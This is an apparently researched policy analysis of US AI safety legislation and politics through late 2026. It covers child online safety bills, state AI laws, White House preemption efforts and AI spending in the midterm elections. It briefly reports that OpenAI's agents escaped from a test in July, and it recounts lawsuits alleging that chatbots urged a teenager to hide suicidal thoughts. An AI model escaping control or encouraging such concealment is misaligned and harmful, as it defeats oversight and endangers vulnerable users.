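Both parties can therefore support rules for private companies, especially if the companies accept them. The chemical programme and the pandemic act had expiry dates, so opponents could end them by preventing a vote on renewal. Advocates should try to keep expiry dates out of an AI safety law, even if that requires concessions, so that opponents would need 60 Senate votes to repeal it.

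### The cost of being quiet

Some advocates would object that politicians neglect issues that get little public attention. The asteroid search is evidence for this, since Congress ordered it and then failed to fund it for years. More recently, Congress created an office for pandemic policy in 2022 with support from both parties. The Trump administration left it largely unstaffed in 2025, with no political consequences for anyone because few voters noticed.

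Funding can also depend on interests that have little to do with the danger. According to The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep*, planetary defence has only a "tenuous hold" on its funding, even after its budget grew to about $200 million a year. When the White House tried to end a mission to the asteroid Apophis run by an Arizona university, a Republican and a Democrat from the state helped to save it, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Trump's NASA cuts would leave U of A asteroid mission dead*. An AI testing body could similarly protect itself by placing laboratories in several states.

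The objection is weaker for work that can survive a few years of low funding. Asteroids large enough to destroy a region hit Earth thousands of years apart on average, so the delay since 2005 has probably done no harm. But AI capabilities are changing within months, and a testing body that spent five years with a very small budget could miss the period when its work mattered most. A quiet approach may still be better for planning, research and government testing, but it is less suited to binding rules on AI companies, because the companies will notice the bill even if voters don't.

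## Child online safety as a route to AI law

Campaigns to protect children online have won majorities in both parties for binding rules on technology companies, despite attracting a lot of attention. Some advocates therefore see child safety as a route to broader AI law. Lawmakers would start with teenagers' use of chatbots, then apply the same audits, reporting duties and lawsuits to frontier models. But by December 2026, Congress had enacted only one of the three best-known federal bills.

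### Why the subject appeals to both parties

Republicans and Democrats can reach the same position from different values. A conservative may see a chatbot that flirts with a 14-year-old as an attack on decency and parents' authority, while a liberal may see a company profiting from harm to someone vulnerable. The usual objection, that adults should choose for themselves, has less force because the law already restricts what companies may sell to children. Members of both parties also want much the same thing from the company, as they did over the advertisements on Backpage. The agreement weakens when a rule could affect lawful speech.

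### The Kids Online Safety Act

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, first introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) in 2022. It would let minors and their parents switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would make platforms use reasonable care in designing features to prevent harms such as eating disorders, suicidal behaviour and compulsive use. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024.

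The House did not vote on the bill that year. Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republicans worried that the duty of care would let federal officials press platforms to remove lawful posts, and some conservatives expected officials to target opponents of abortion, among others. Some civil liberties groups feared that Republican officials would use the same power against material on sexuality and gender. Elon Musk endorsed the bill in the last weeks of the session, but it still failed.

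In March 2026 a House committee approved a weaker version on party lines, as part of a package called the KIDS Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress* (2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, then negotiated a text both could support. It let states keep stronger protections, whereas the first version would have overridden state laws on the same subjects, as Bernard (2026) explains in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The House passed the new text on 29 June by 267 to 117, under a fast-track procedure that required a two-thirds majority.

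The House text has no duty of care. It would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address a shorter list of harms, which includes violent threats and sexual exploitation but not depression or eating disorders. Blumenthal called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to SAN's *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*.

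In August, a Senate committee approved its own version with the duty of care. On 30 September, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, who had voted against the bill in 2024, objected (Biometric Update's *45 attorneys general back KOSA as age verification question remains open*). Two weeks earlier, Paul had blocked a Republican colleague's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems.

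At the end of November the full Senate had still not voted on KOSA, and Blumenthal hoped to attach it to another measure, according to Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026). If that fails, the bill must go through committee again in 2027. By then Blackburn will be governor of Tennessee, so Blumenthal will need a new Republican partner.

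### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act had a narrower aim, which was to curb the sharing of intimate images, including AI-generated fakes, without consent. One case behind it was that of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate used AI to turn her photographs into fake nude images and shared them. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. It passed the Senate without a recorded vote and the House by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

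The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Civil liberties groups warn that false requests could take down lawful pictures. Even so, platforms need far less judgement to follow this rule than they would to meet a duty to prevent depression. The law covers the people who post the images and the platforms that host them, but puts no duty on the companies whose models generate them.

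### The chatbot cases and the GUARD Act

The push to regulate AI companions came largely from a few families. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a character on Character.AI, a service for talking to simulated personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She later told senators that its chatbots had sexually groomed her son and that one had claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, according to Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*.

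The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT urged him to hide his suicidal thoughts from his family. Mandi Furniss, another mother, told senators that a chatbot had called killing one's parents an understandable response to limits on screen time.

These are the families' accounts, and the companies dispute responsibility. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided them. It is also unclear how common such harm is. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that more than a million users a week sent messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*. That figure covers users of all ages and doesn't measure whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

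Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would bar companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18, make them verify users' ages, and create criminal penalties for chatbots that engage minors in sexual conversation or push them towards self-harm. On 30 April 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22 to 0, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

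The committee first narrowed the bill. It would now require age checks only for companion chatbots, not for AI systems generally, and would no longer make it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations. Alex Padilla, a Democrat, and Cruz voted yes but wanted further changes. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by December. Other bipartisan pairs of senators have introduced competing chatbot bills.

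### State laws on companions

States have moved faster than Congress. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that he thought could amount to a ban on minors using the chatbots. New York also requires companion services to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and to disclose that they are not human.

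Republican-leaning states have also taken up child online safety. Nebraska's legislature unanimously passed a chatbot law in April 2026 that requires safeguards against violent and sexual content, according to HPPR's *After failing to pass online protections for minors, Kansas lawmakers appear eager* (2026). In Kansas, the state Senate passed a bill requiring app stores to check ages and obtain parents' consent, but the House declined to take it up after technology lobbyists spoke with members.

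Federal proposals to override state AI laws usually spare child-safety laws. Trump's December 2025 order exempts them from the preemption it asks Congress to enact. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from adding rules on developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, but would keep state protections for minors.

A state couldn't use that exemption to protect a frontier safety rule simply by putting the rule in a child-safety bill. A failed Utah bill would have required large developers to publish a general safety plan, report safety incidents to the state, and, if minors were likely to use their chatbots, publish a child protection plan. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the FRONTIER Act exempts rules for minors from its ban, but the ban would still cover the core of that bill.

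### What the bills contain

The table shows how much of what AI safety advocates want for frontier models is in the child-safety measures. Its information on the House and Senate bills comes mainly from the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The information on audits in the Senate bill comes from a summary by Senator Mark Warner, one of the bill's sponsors, in Hampton Roads Messenger's *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bill Protecting Children from AI*.

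| Measure | Stage in December 2026 | Testing before release | Incident reports to government | Outside audits | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | In force | No | No | No | Prison or fines for people who post images; federal action against platforms |
| KOSA (Senate) | Awaiting a Senate vote | No | No | Yes | Federal and state lawsuits |
| KIDS Act (House) | Passed the House | No | No | Yes, every year | Federal and state lawsuits |
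| GUARD Act | Awaiting a Senate vote | No | No | No | Criminal fines of $250,000 per offence |
| California companion law | In force | No | Yearly counts of crisis referrals, from 2027 | No | Lawsuits by injured users |

The audit rule in the KIDS Act is the closest match. Platforms would have to hire an independent auditor within 18 months and every year after that. They would have to send the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, and publish part of them. The auditor would examine whether minors use the platform, what safeguards it offers and how it handles complaints, but would not test any AI models.

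The rule also applies only to services whose main purpose is sharing user-made content and that let users find and follow each other. ChatGPT doesn't fit that description. The package has separate rules for chatbots, which must disclose that they aren't human, give crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. There is no audit requirement in Bernard's summary of these rules.

The bills would add little expertise to government. The KIDS Act orders a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health and sets up a body to coordinate research. The FTC would enforce the bills, but its staff are mostly lawyers and economists, and laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities require people with different skills.

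### The case for starting with children

Supporters of this route can point to the House vote on the KIDS Act, in which many Republicans accepted a federal minimum that leaves states free to go further. Many safety advocates want the same arrangement for frontier AI, but the compromise has not carried over so far. Lori Trahan proposed it for the FRONTIER Act in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month.

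The argument about trust has a similar problem, because Hawley and Blumenthal's cooperation on child safety may be a result of their alliance on AI. The two senators, who wrote the GUARD Act, are also pressing for a vote on a bill to create a federal programme that evaluates advanced AI systems, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley and Chris Murphy, another GUARD Act sponsor, later proposed to make companies liable for hacking by AI agents. But Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill a month before the GUARD Act and had worked together on AI since 2023.

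The strongest evidence for the child-safety route comes from the courts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's lawsuit proceed. She treated the Character.AI app as a product, at least for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. If other courts agree, people injured by any badly designed AI system could sue its developer under product liability law. Hawley already argues that AI agents should count as products. But a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

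State lawsuits have also produced more than Congress has. In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle with the states for up to about $17 billion and to accept new limits on how minors use Facebook and Instagram. A court still has to approve the settlement.

### The case against

The claim that child safety uses up the available votes is partly right. Senators can vote for two popular bills, so votes are less scarce than floor time and committee attention. KOSA has not become law after nearly five years, even though 91 senators supported it in 2024. Politicians who pass a chatbot law can also tell voters that Congress has dealt with AI. But there is little evidence yet that child safety has pushed aside a frontier bill, and Republican leaders opposed the frontier proposals of September 2026 for other reasons.

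A more important weakness is that child-safety rules apply only once a minor uses a product. Some of the worst dangers could arise earlier, inside a company, for example if it uses an unreleased model for research or if AI agents escape from a test. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, and no child-safety rule would have applied.

Child-safety bills also bring disputes that a frontier bill can avoid. Both versions of KOSA state that they do not require age checks, but platforms would have duties towards users they should have known were minors. In a Techdirt article, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that companies would respond by checking everyone's age. Courts have struck down some state limits on minors' access to online platforms, although the Supreme Court has upheld age checks for pornography sites, according to the Congressional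 Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). A law requiring audits of frontier models would not involve age checks, and combining it with a child-safety bill would expose it to these objections without improving safety.

The greatest danger is that Congress will pass child-safety laws in exchange for limits on state AI regulation. In June 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban on state AI laws that exempted child-safety rules, then abandoned the deal because she thought it still left children exposed. The Senate removed the ban the next day. A year later she was reportedly leading talks on a package that would limit state AI regulation in return for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and other bills, according to Biometric Update's *US child safety bill advances as lawmakers debate age assurance, AI rules*.

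The exemption for child-safety laws makes such a deal easier to accept. Child-safety groups could keep their state laws and gain a federal one, while states lost their power to regulate frontier developers. These groups have been among the most effective opponents of preemption, and AI safety advocates would struggle to stop it without them. For now, many of the groups' allies also want to protect state authority. When 45 attorneys general from both parties endorsed the Senate's KOSA in November, they stressed that it would let states go further.

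Advocates who still want to use this route could ask for the KIDS Act's chatbot rules to also require companies to pay for independent tests before releasing a model that minors can use, and to report serious harm to the government. Because teenagers use general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the tests would cover some of the most capable models on the market. But both requirements would give the industry a new reason to fight the bill, and the GUARD Act won its unanimous committee vote only after senators had narrowed it.

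## AI laws in Republican-led states

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so states have written most of the country's AI rules, and Republican-led states were among the first to do so. Most of their laws deal with disclosure, imitations of real people, government use of AI, or children. Only one of the main bills in these states dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier AI, a Utah bill that failed in 2026 after the White House objected.

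### What the states passed and rejected

| Main aim | Measure | Result | Main duties | Covers catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Tennessee's ELVIS Act (2024) | Law, unanimous in both chambers | Get permission before using someone's voice or likeness commercially, including AI imitations | No |
| Consumer protection | Utah's AI Policy Act (2024) | Law | Tell customers who ask that they are dealing with AI | No |
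| Government use | Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act (2025) | Law, 31–0 in the Senate | Public agencies and health care providers must disclose AI; nobody may develop AI to encourage suicide or crime | No |
| Limits on regulation | Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | Law | The state needs a compelling reason to restrict private computing; AI that runs critical infrastructure needs a risk policy | Barely |
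| Consumer protection | Florida's "AI Bill of Rights" (2026) | 35–2 and 37–1 in the Senate, no House vote | Disclose chatbots; give parents control over children's use of them | No |
| Consumer protection | Utah's companion chatbot bill (2026) | 68–1 in the House, failed in the Senate | Remind minors every hour that they are talking to a machine | No |
| Catastrophic risk | Utah's AI Transparency Act (2026) | 8–0 in committee, no final vote | Publish safety plans; report incidents to the state | Yes |

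Few of these votes divided the parties. All 31 Texas senators, 20 Republicans and 11 Democrats, voted for the state's law (*Texas Senate approves TRAIGA, the landmark Texas Responsible AI Act*, 2025). In Florida, the only two senators who voted against the bill in March were Republicans, News From The States reported, and one of them cast the only vote against it in April (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). Republicans hold about 60 of the 75 seats in the Utah House, so more than 50 of them must have supported the chatbot bill. It then fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

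Tennessee's law appealed to Nashville's musicians, who feared that software would copy their voices. It lets people sue companies whose tools mainly produce unauthorised imitations. In December 2025 Becky Massey, a Republican state senator, went much further and proposed making it a felony to train AI to give emotional support in open-ended conversations. Montana's law, by contrast, protects a right to own and use computers, and it could make a later state law on frontier models harder to defend in court.

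The AI law that Texas governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 was much narrower than the comprehensive 2024 draft, a "significant departure" according to Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). It bans developing or deploying AI in order to discriminate, lets the attorney general request "high-level" information from companies, and creates a 36-month programme in which developers can test products with some legal protection. Ackie, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation*, found that most of the duties fall on government bodies and very few on private firms. Unlike Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the Texas law also rules out claims based on disparate impact, the theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if unintended.

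States passed more AI laws in 2026, but no Republican-led state regulated frontier developers. Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulated chatbots. Utah passed bills on fake nude images, AI in classrooms and defamation by AI-generated fakes, according to Fox 13's *2026 Utah legislature on energy and technology* (2026). Democratic-controlled states, including California and New York, passed the frontier safety laws. Republicans in Democratic-controlled states have sometimes supported such laws. In Illinois, a bill requiring developers to hire an independent auditor passed almost unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026).

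### Utah's frontier safety bill

Doug Fiefia, the Republican who proposed Utah's AI Transparency Act, used to work on AI products at Google. His bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), covers developers that use at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it puts most of the duties on those with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies would have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to release summaries of their risk assessments before deploying a new model.

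The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The model could do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. This Republican bill explicitly includes loss of control, unlike the federal catastrophic risk act of 2022.

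The bill would have given developers 15 days to report a safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Every three months, developers would also have had to report on the risks of using their own models internally, including models the public never sees. The maximum penalty would have been $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers would have had to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but the bill did not require outside audits. This is a weaker duty than the one in Illinois.

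On 27 January 2026 a Utah House committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent, on a motion by Doug Owens, a Democrat. According to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026), supporters who testified included the president of Utah Parents United, a parents' group, and several campaigners for children's online safety. The opponents came from TechNet, a technology industry group, and the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation. Child safety helped gather support for a bill that also addressed catastrophic risk, as advocates of pairing the two issues would expect.

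The bill then stopped on the House floor. In a memo dated 12 February, the White House told Utah's leaders that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The one-sentence memo gives no legal argument (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)).

It is unclear whether the memo stopped the bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates the decision to set the bill aside to 5 February, a week before the memo, while UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo before the decision. But Isenstadt reported that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, so the pressure may have begun before either date. Republican House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concerns about a state making rules that touch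 on national security (Utah News Dispatch, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, 2026).

Some Republicans had their own objections to the bill. State Senator Daniel McCay complained that it went beyond child safety by protecting whistleblowers and forcing companies to disclose risks, and that it would have driven the AI business out of Utah (AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026)). Fiefia challenged McCay in the June primary and won by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast. The result shows that a Republican in at least one district can defy the White House on AI and still win a primary, but not that he won because of AI. Utah's Senate president and another prominent Republican legislator lost their primaries on the same day (KSL's *Stuart Adams, Trevor Lee, Dan McCay lose reelection bids in Utah Legislature*), so voters may simply have been tired of incumbents.

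### The White House against state laws

After the Senate removed the proposed ban on state AI laws from the 2025 budget bill, the administration tried to discourage those laws without waiting for Congress. Trump's order of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave instructions to several parts of the government:

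- The attorney general had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and deny the states that had them part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission had to look for ways to override state laws under their existing powers.

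The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state rules. Its exceptions for child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI apply only to that proposed law, so the order does not bar the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The White House later said it would not target such laws.

The White House published the draft on 20 March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, decide where data centres go, and set rules for their own use of AI. States could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. The framework recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI. Frontier developers would therefore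 lose their state regulators without getting a dedicated federal one. However, existing agencies would keep their powers, and the framework calls for national security agencies to understand frontier models.

Law professor Saurabh Vishnubhakat says in AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that the White House's framework, if enacted, "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code while leaving some parts standing". The ban on developing AI to encourage suicide or crime seems most likely to be overridden, because it regulates development.

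By mid-2026 the administration had made little use of its formal powers. In June the Los Angeles Times found no sign that the administration had sued a state or withheld money under the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), however, reports a Justice Department suit over Colorado's law. Colorado replaced that law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as partly overridden. Informal pressure seems to have achieved more, since AP reports that the administration's resistance also stalled AI bills in Louisiana and Missouri.

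Florida is a less clear case. Governor Ron DeSantis had argued that "there needs to be a way to pull the plug" on AI (WUSF (2026)), and the Senate passed his AI bill twice. House Speaker Daniel Perez, a Republican, refused to take it up, citing Trump's view that AI policy belongs to the federal government. He also objected that nobody had filed the bill before the special session in April (Mitchell (2026), in *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill*). The House under Perez opposed most of DeSantis's ideas, according to News From The States, and it rejected his proposal on vaccine exemptions the same day as the AI bill. Perez may have used Trump's position to justify a decision he would have made anyway.

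### The argument from states' rights

Federalism, the division of power between the national government and the states, gives conservatives a reason to resist Trump on AI without opposing his party. Fiefia told Republican activists that defending states' rights was especially important under a Republican president, because it showed that their belief in the principle was sincere.

Some Republican state legislators made a practical case for state AI laws. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who sponsored a chatbot safety bill, said, "I am mildly interested in what the federal government's doing at this point," and argued that states see problems first and can act faster. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, would prefer a strong federal law but wants states to keep their powers until one exists (NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)).

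Republican officials have also joined Democrats in opposing federal limits on state AI laws. In December 2025 the Republican attorneys general of Tennessee and Utah joined 21 Democrats in telling the Federal Communications Commission that it had no power to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026). In June Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the draft Great American AI Act. In September nearly half of the country's attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI "immediately" without blocking state laws (Steele, *AGs Push Congress To Regulate AI But Not Preempt State Laws*, 2026).

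Besides the argument about China, supporters of a single national standard say that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for start-ups. The White House adds that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy. This argument is quite strong for frontier models, which a company trains once and sells everywhere, so the strictest large state could in effect set the rules for the whole country. It is weaker for a chatbot's conversations with children in Utah, because states already regulate how businesses treat their residents.

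Several Republican governors accept that distinction. On 22 November 2026 the National Governors Association published principles on AI through a council led by Democrat Wes Moore of Maryland and Republican Mike Braun of Indiana. Republican Spencer Cox of Utah is also a member. The council wants the federal government to handle risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI (PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). It also called for independent evaluations or audits of frontier models and reports of serious safety incidents, according to a summary reproduced in Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026).

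Federalism is therefore a useful but limited argument for AI safety advocates. It appeals to a conservative principle and wins Republican allies against preemption, including some who have no strong views on AI. But it only addresses who should make the rules, so a Republican can use it to defend both Utah's right to regulate AI and Montana's right to discourage regulation. If the governors' division of labour became law, advocates would need Congress to act on frontier AI, and Trump could veto its bills.

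### How firm the conservative position is

Judging by their record, conservatives have a tradition of regulating AI, but only narrowly. Republican legislatures have repeatedly voted, sometimes unanimously, to protect children, personal identity and consumers from AI, and to control how government uses it. They started before Trump's order and continued after it. State lawmakers, including Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Republican voters seem to want this too. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, about six in ten Republicans wanted more government involvement.

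The tradition has been weak whenever a bill covered the developers of the most capable models or the president objected. The laws that Republican-led states enacted in 2026 mostly fall within what the White House framework would allow. No Republican-led state in the cases here enacted an AI law after the White House had openly opposed it. In his signing statement for the Texas law, reproduced with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), Abbott even planned for the state to back down. He told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if federal law came to forbid states from enforcing AI rules.

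Deference to Trump is only part of the explanation. Texas weakened its bill months before the December order, probably in large part out of concern for business. Utah's companion chatbot bill failed in the Senate even though the White House says it has never told a state that it can't protect children. State legislators also have little incentive to pass frontier AI rules, because the benefits go mostly to people elsewhere and the companies can threaten to invest in another state.

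The Utah bill is still somewhat encouraging for advocates. A Republican-led committee approved the bill, which dealt with loss of control, by 8–0, so the content alone did not put Republicans off. The bill ran into difficulty when the president's staff took a side, as research on party cues would predict.

### After the November elections

Texas will be the first test of what changes under a Democratic governor. Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott in November and takes office in January 2027 as the state's first Democratic governor in more than three decades. The 2025 law stays in force, and she can withdraw Abbott's instruction to put federal funding first. However, she will probably face a Republican-led legislature, and she campaigned mainly on schools and household costs (KJZZ's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa wins race for Texas governor, ousting Greg Abbott* (2026)). On AI, she joined other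 Democrats in calling for a moratorium on data centres (CBS News' *Hinojosa defeats Abbott, makes history as Texas' first Democratic governor in decades* (2026)).

A Democratic governor could make cross-party AI laws harder to pass in Texas. Republican senators voted unanimously for a bill that Abbott later signed, but they may be less willing to pass one that Hinojosa promotes. Merkley and Stecula's work on climate suggests that advocates should ask a Republican legislator to lead any new Texas bill and ask the governor only to sign it.

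Several Republicans with a record on AI are changing jobs. As governor of Tennessee, Marsha Blackburn will have her own state powers to defend. Fiefia is moving to the Utah Senate. DeSantis leaves office in January, so Florida's bill will lose its main champion.

The new Congress is less likely to pass a statute overriding state laws, but the December order remains in force and the administration can keep sending memos. If Fiefia reintroduces his frontier bill in 2027, Utah's Republicans will have to decide whether to pass it over the White House's objection.

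## Alliances with right-wing and left-wing critics of Big Tech in the 2026 elections

The Utah Republicans who resisted the White House have allies in Washington, where some conservatives distrust large technology companies as much as Democrats do. AI safety advocates have worked with these conservatives since 2025, and with the Democratic left, which campaigned against the same companies in 2026. These alliances could keep AI from becoming one party's issue if the two factions balance each other, but they could speed up a partisan split if one faction supplies most of the money and wins most of the seats.

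### What each faction wants

Senator Josh Hawley is the most prominent elected Republican critic of Big Tech. He told Everett (2025), in *Hawley warns Republicans*, that "our future is to be a working-class party". His AI LEAD Act, written with the Democrat Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products, making it easier to sue their makers. On 11 November 2026, eight days after the midterms, he called for a national moratorium on data centres. According to Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), he listed it among goals for Senate Republicans' last weeks in control, alongside defunding Planned Parenthood and passing the SAVE America Act, a voting bill that Democrats oppose. Few Democrats could support that list, even if they wanted the moratorium.

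Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, goes further than Hawley on the most extreme risks. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Institute for Family Studies focuses on children, families and states' right to protect them. Daniel Cochrane, a senior fellow there, said after the election that Americans "reject the alliance of Big AI and Big Government" (McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, *Big Tech goes down with GOP*).

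The second half of Cochrane's phrase points to a disagreement with AI safety advocates, many of whom want a strong federal regulator. Conservatives who distrust the government as much as they distrust the companies may prefer lawsuits and state laws. They may also oppose a treaty with China, which a worldwide halt to advanced AI would probably require.

Progressive anti-monopolists care more about who profits from AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren and several House Democrats wrote to McDonald's in November about its alleged use of AI and customer data to charge different prices in different places. If she leads the Senate Banking Committee, she could also investigate the Wall Street firms that finance the AI boom. In October, House progressives proposed a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the boom ends in a crash, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in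 the Midterms* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wants a national ban on new data centres, and his superintelligence bill would pause advanced AI.

On a pause, this faction's leaders are closer to AI safety advocates than most Republicans are. Abdul El-Sayed, the new Democratic senator from Michigan, wants both a pause on the most powerful systems and a treaty with China to ban superintelligence, according to The Korea Times' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump* (2026). But Gage says left-wing populists believe the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. Someone who believes that might be satisfied if the government broke up the largest developers, while a safety advocate might fear that more companies would then race to build the same systems. An anti-monopolist, in turn, might object that licensing protects the companies that can afford a licence.

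The two factions agree most on data centres, where the benefit to AI safety is least direct. A moratorium might slow growth in developers' computing power, but it would not require developers to test their models. Companies can also build elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia.

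### Who paid

Four groups did most of the spending on AI in the 2026 campaign. The table uses Gage's account of their donors and aims.

| Group | Main donors | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Supported candidates who favour one light federal law over state laws, through Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans |
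| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to a linked nonprofit; Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Supported candidates who favour binding rules, through Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI-industry employees; unions of teachers and professors | Attacked candidates it saw as close to the industry |
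| Tomorrow Together | Democratic Party donors | Attacked Republicans over AI and data centres |

Public First says it spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future says it spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. Federal filings up to 6 November show only $27.9 million for the industry side and a combined $44.4 million for Public First, the two populist groups and their allies.

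Most of the difference probably comes from what the filings cover. These figures count money spent for or against named candidates for Congress. They leave out salaries, issue advertisements, and races for state office, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship. Anthropic also barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Trackers differ too. One run by the writer Molly White counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The groups had until 3 December to file their final reports, which could raise all these figures.

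Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million, according to HR News. The three gifts to Leading the Future in the table total $75 million. Subtracting the $54 million it spent leaves $21 million, close to the roughly $20 million the network had left after the election. The $125 million therefore seems to have included promises, and donors did not keep all of them. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and the network reported no new donations from April to the end of September.

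According to the filings, supporters of stricter rules outspent the industry's super PACs. But Republicans still received far more technology money than Democrats did. Elon Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, mostly for Republicans. Brockman also gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC in September 2025, almost a quarter of what it raised in the second half of that year (Schouten 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*).

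### The Bores primary

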